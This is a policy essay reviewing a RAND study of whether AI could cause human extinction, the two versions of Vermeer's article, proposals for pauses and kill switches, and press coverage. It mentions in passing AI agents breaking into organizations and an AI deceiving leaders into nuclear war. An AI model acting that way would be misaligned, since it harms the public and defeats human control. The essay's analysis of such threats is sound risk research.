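If the total risk is one in a billion, this calculation could not justify any delay. If the risk is 10 percent, a year's delay would be justified even in the bottom row, provided it removed about one twenty-seventh of that risk. Vermeer's conclusion therefore depends on the size of the risk, which his team declined to estimate.

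The calculation leaves out people whom AI might lift out of poverty, disasters it might help prevent, and future generations. Counting future generations makes a very large difference. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued that delaying technology could cause an enormous loss, because it would delay the spread of life beyond the Earth. But he also argued, on utilitarian grounds that few governments use for planning, that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

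A stronger objection to slowing down is that the delay might not reduce the risk. If one country stops and its rivals continue, it loses some of AI's benefits while the danger remains, and less careful developers may take the lead. Supporters of a halt recognize this problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says a halt would need to include "all relevant companies and governments". It cites Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

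A pause could also last much longer than anyone intended, because an official would have to declare advanced AI safe to end it, and no official wants to be wrong about that.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes a halt in two stages. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally. Later, they would coordinate a halt to the most advanced AI work. Building the switch would give governments considerable power over computing, which is a real drawback, but people would keep most of the benefits of AI until somebody used the switch. Vermeer's argument against shutting everything down is no reason to reject the first stage.

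### Pacing AI in 2026

By September 2026, American politicians were arguing about proposals of this kind. Klare reports that Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced legislation to pause the development of AI data centers and had called on President Trump to agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, to ban superintelligent AI. In the House, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to quickly disable a system that behaves recklessly. Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax", and Silicon Valley investors also opposed restrictions.

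*How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that several executives had endorsed slowing down for safety reasons. It also quotes a skeptic, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He thinks the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and are tempting to AI companies because they help with recruiting.

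Only some of these proposals resemble the shutdown Vermeer rejected. The Kill Switch Act would let development continue, so someone could accept his whole argument and still vote for it. A ban on superintelligence would let people keep using current models.

In October, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reported on a study in the medical journal The Lancet. The study describes malicious use of AI and nuclear war as unlikely but apocalyptic in scale, which separates probability from severity more clearly than the phrase "highly uncertain" does. Unlike RAND, it treats nuclear war as an extinction threat.

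RAND has some evidence on which rules might be practical. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 experts in the United States to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The experts considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop or use AI the least. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely for five to ten years.

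These answers support Vermeer's preference for milder measures, but partly for a different reason. The experts were judging feasibility as well as desirability, so a poor rating may mean they doubted a government would adopt the rule, rather than expected the rule to fail. They also answered in January and February 2025, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organizations. A panel asked today might consider strict rules more feasible, or only more desirable.

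### The report and the two versions of the article

Scientific American published Vermeer's article online in May 2025 and a revised version in its September print edition. The magazine's website now carries the revised text.

The online version is more dismissive. After quoting the statement on extinction risk, which both versions misdate, Vermeer writes "Okay, guys." When explaining why he proposed the project, he also calls himself skeptical that AI could cause extinction. The print version omits both remarks, though it still says the team swallowed its skepticism.

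In other places the revision made the article more confident. Online, Vermeer says the team's "starting hypothesis" was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread to wipe out. In Scientific American's print edition, he states as fact that "humans are simply too adaptable", then describes two ways this might be false. According to the print subtitle, "a little math" will show that extinction wouldn't be easy, but the article contains hardly any math.

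| Subject | Report | Online article | Print article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Could not determine whether extinction is likely, but could not rule it out | "A plausible extinction threat" | "A plausible extinction threat" |
| Potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's contribution is unclear | A few hundred megatons would be enough, with no doubt about AI's contribution | Same as online |
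| Extinction, in the question about precaution | Not a plausible outcome unless an actor intends it | A "plausible" outcome of AI development | A "possible" outcome of AI development |

On pandemics, both versions of the article go further than the report, at least for readers who take "plausible" to mean fairly likely.

The print version also leaves out a sentence saying that people might deliberately create an AI with all four capabilities, though it keeps the possibility that someone could do so by accident. This was a poor cut, because a person who wants an AI to cause extinction is at least as easy to imagine as an accident that produces all four capabilities.

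Neither version of the article mentions that an attacker might combine several methods, or describes how an AI could deceive leaders into a nuclear war. In June 2025, when only the online version existed, the Existential Risk Observatory found the report more nuanced and more worrying than the article, though it thought both had neglected loss of control.

### How the press changed the message

The Sociable reported on the day of publication that RAND had "war-gamed" three scenarios, and also called them simulations. In a wargame, people play opposing sides and respond to each other's moves, as officials did in RAND's separate exercise about a robot insurgency. A simulation runs a model to see what happens. By Vermeer's account, the extinction team instead worked out in detail how an AI might kill everyone and looked for obstacles. Readers may take "three simulations" to mean that an AI tried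 to destroy humanity three times and failed, which would be much stronger evidence of safety than RAND had.

The Sociable also wrote that AI was "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own, although the RAND team hadn't estimated a probability. But it quoted the report at length, including the team's doubt about what an AI would add to the gas scenario, so it covered that finding more fully than Vermeer did.

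ConsumerAffairs changed the order of the threats. It calls climate change an unlikely route to extinction in its opening summary, and pandemics the most plausible threat in a later heading. The body of the article explains that a few hundred megatons of potent gases could make the planet uninhabitable, but someone who reads only the summary would think that the scenario RAND considered a true extinction threat is unlikely.

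The same article contains quotations that appear in neither version of Vermeer's piece. One has him saying that the four capabilities "are being developed, even if unintentionally". He wrote that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, and that developers were trying to make AI more autonomous. The article also says he recommended "monitoring" the gases, when he had called for restricting them.

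The Associated Press story of September 2026 cites a RAND report from the previous year without giving its title, but the description closely matches the extinction report. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND concluded that AI couldn't "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if governments put AI into the decision chain. The story does not mention the gas scenario or RAND's verdict on extinction.

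RAND's finding on extinction did not depend on the safeguards, but readers of the story could easily conclude that nuclear weapons would threaten human extinction as soon as the safeguards weakened.

Few experts seem to have responded to the report publicly. The most detailed critique is the essay by the Observatory, a campaigning group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites RAND's report, but the citation doesn't show whether its writers agreed with it. There is little sign that climate scientists have checked the figure of a few hundred megatons, or that epidemiologists have examined the assumption that some communities would isolate themselves in time.
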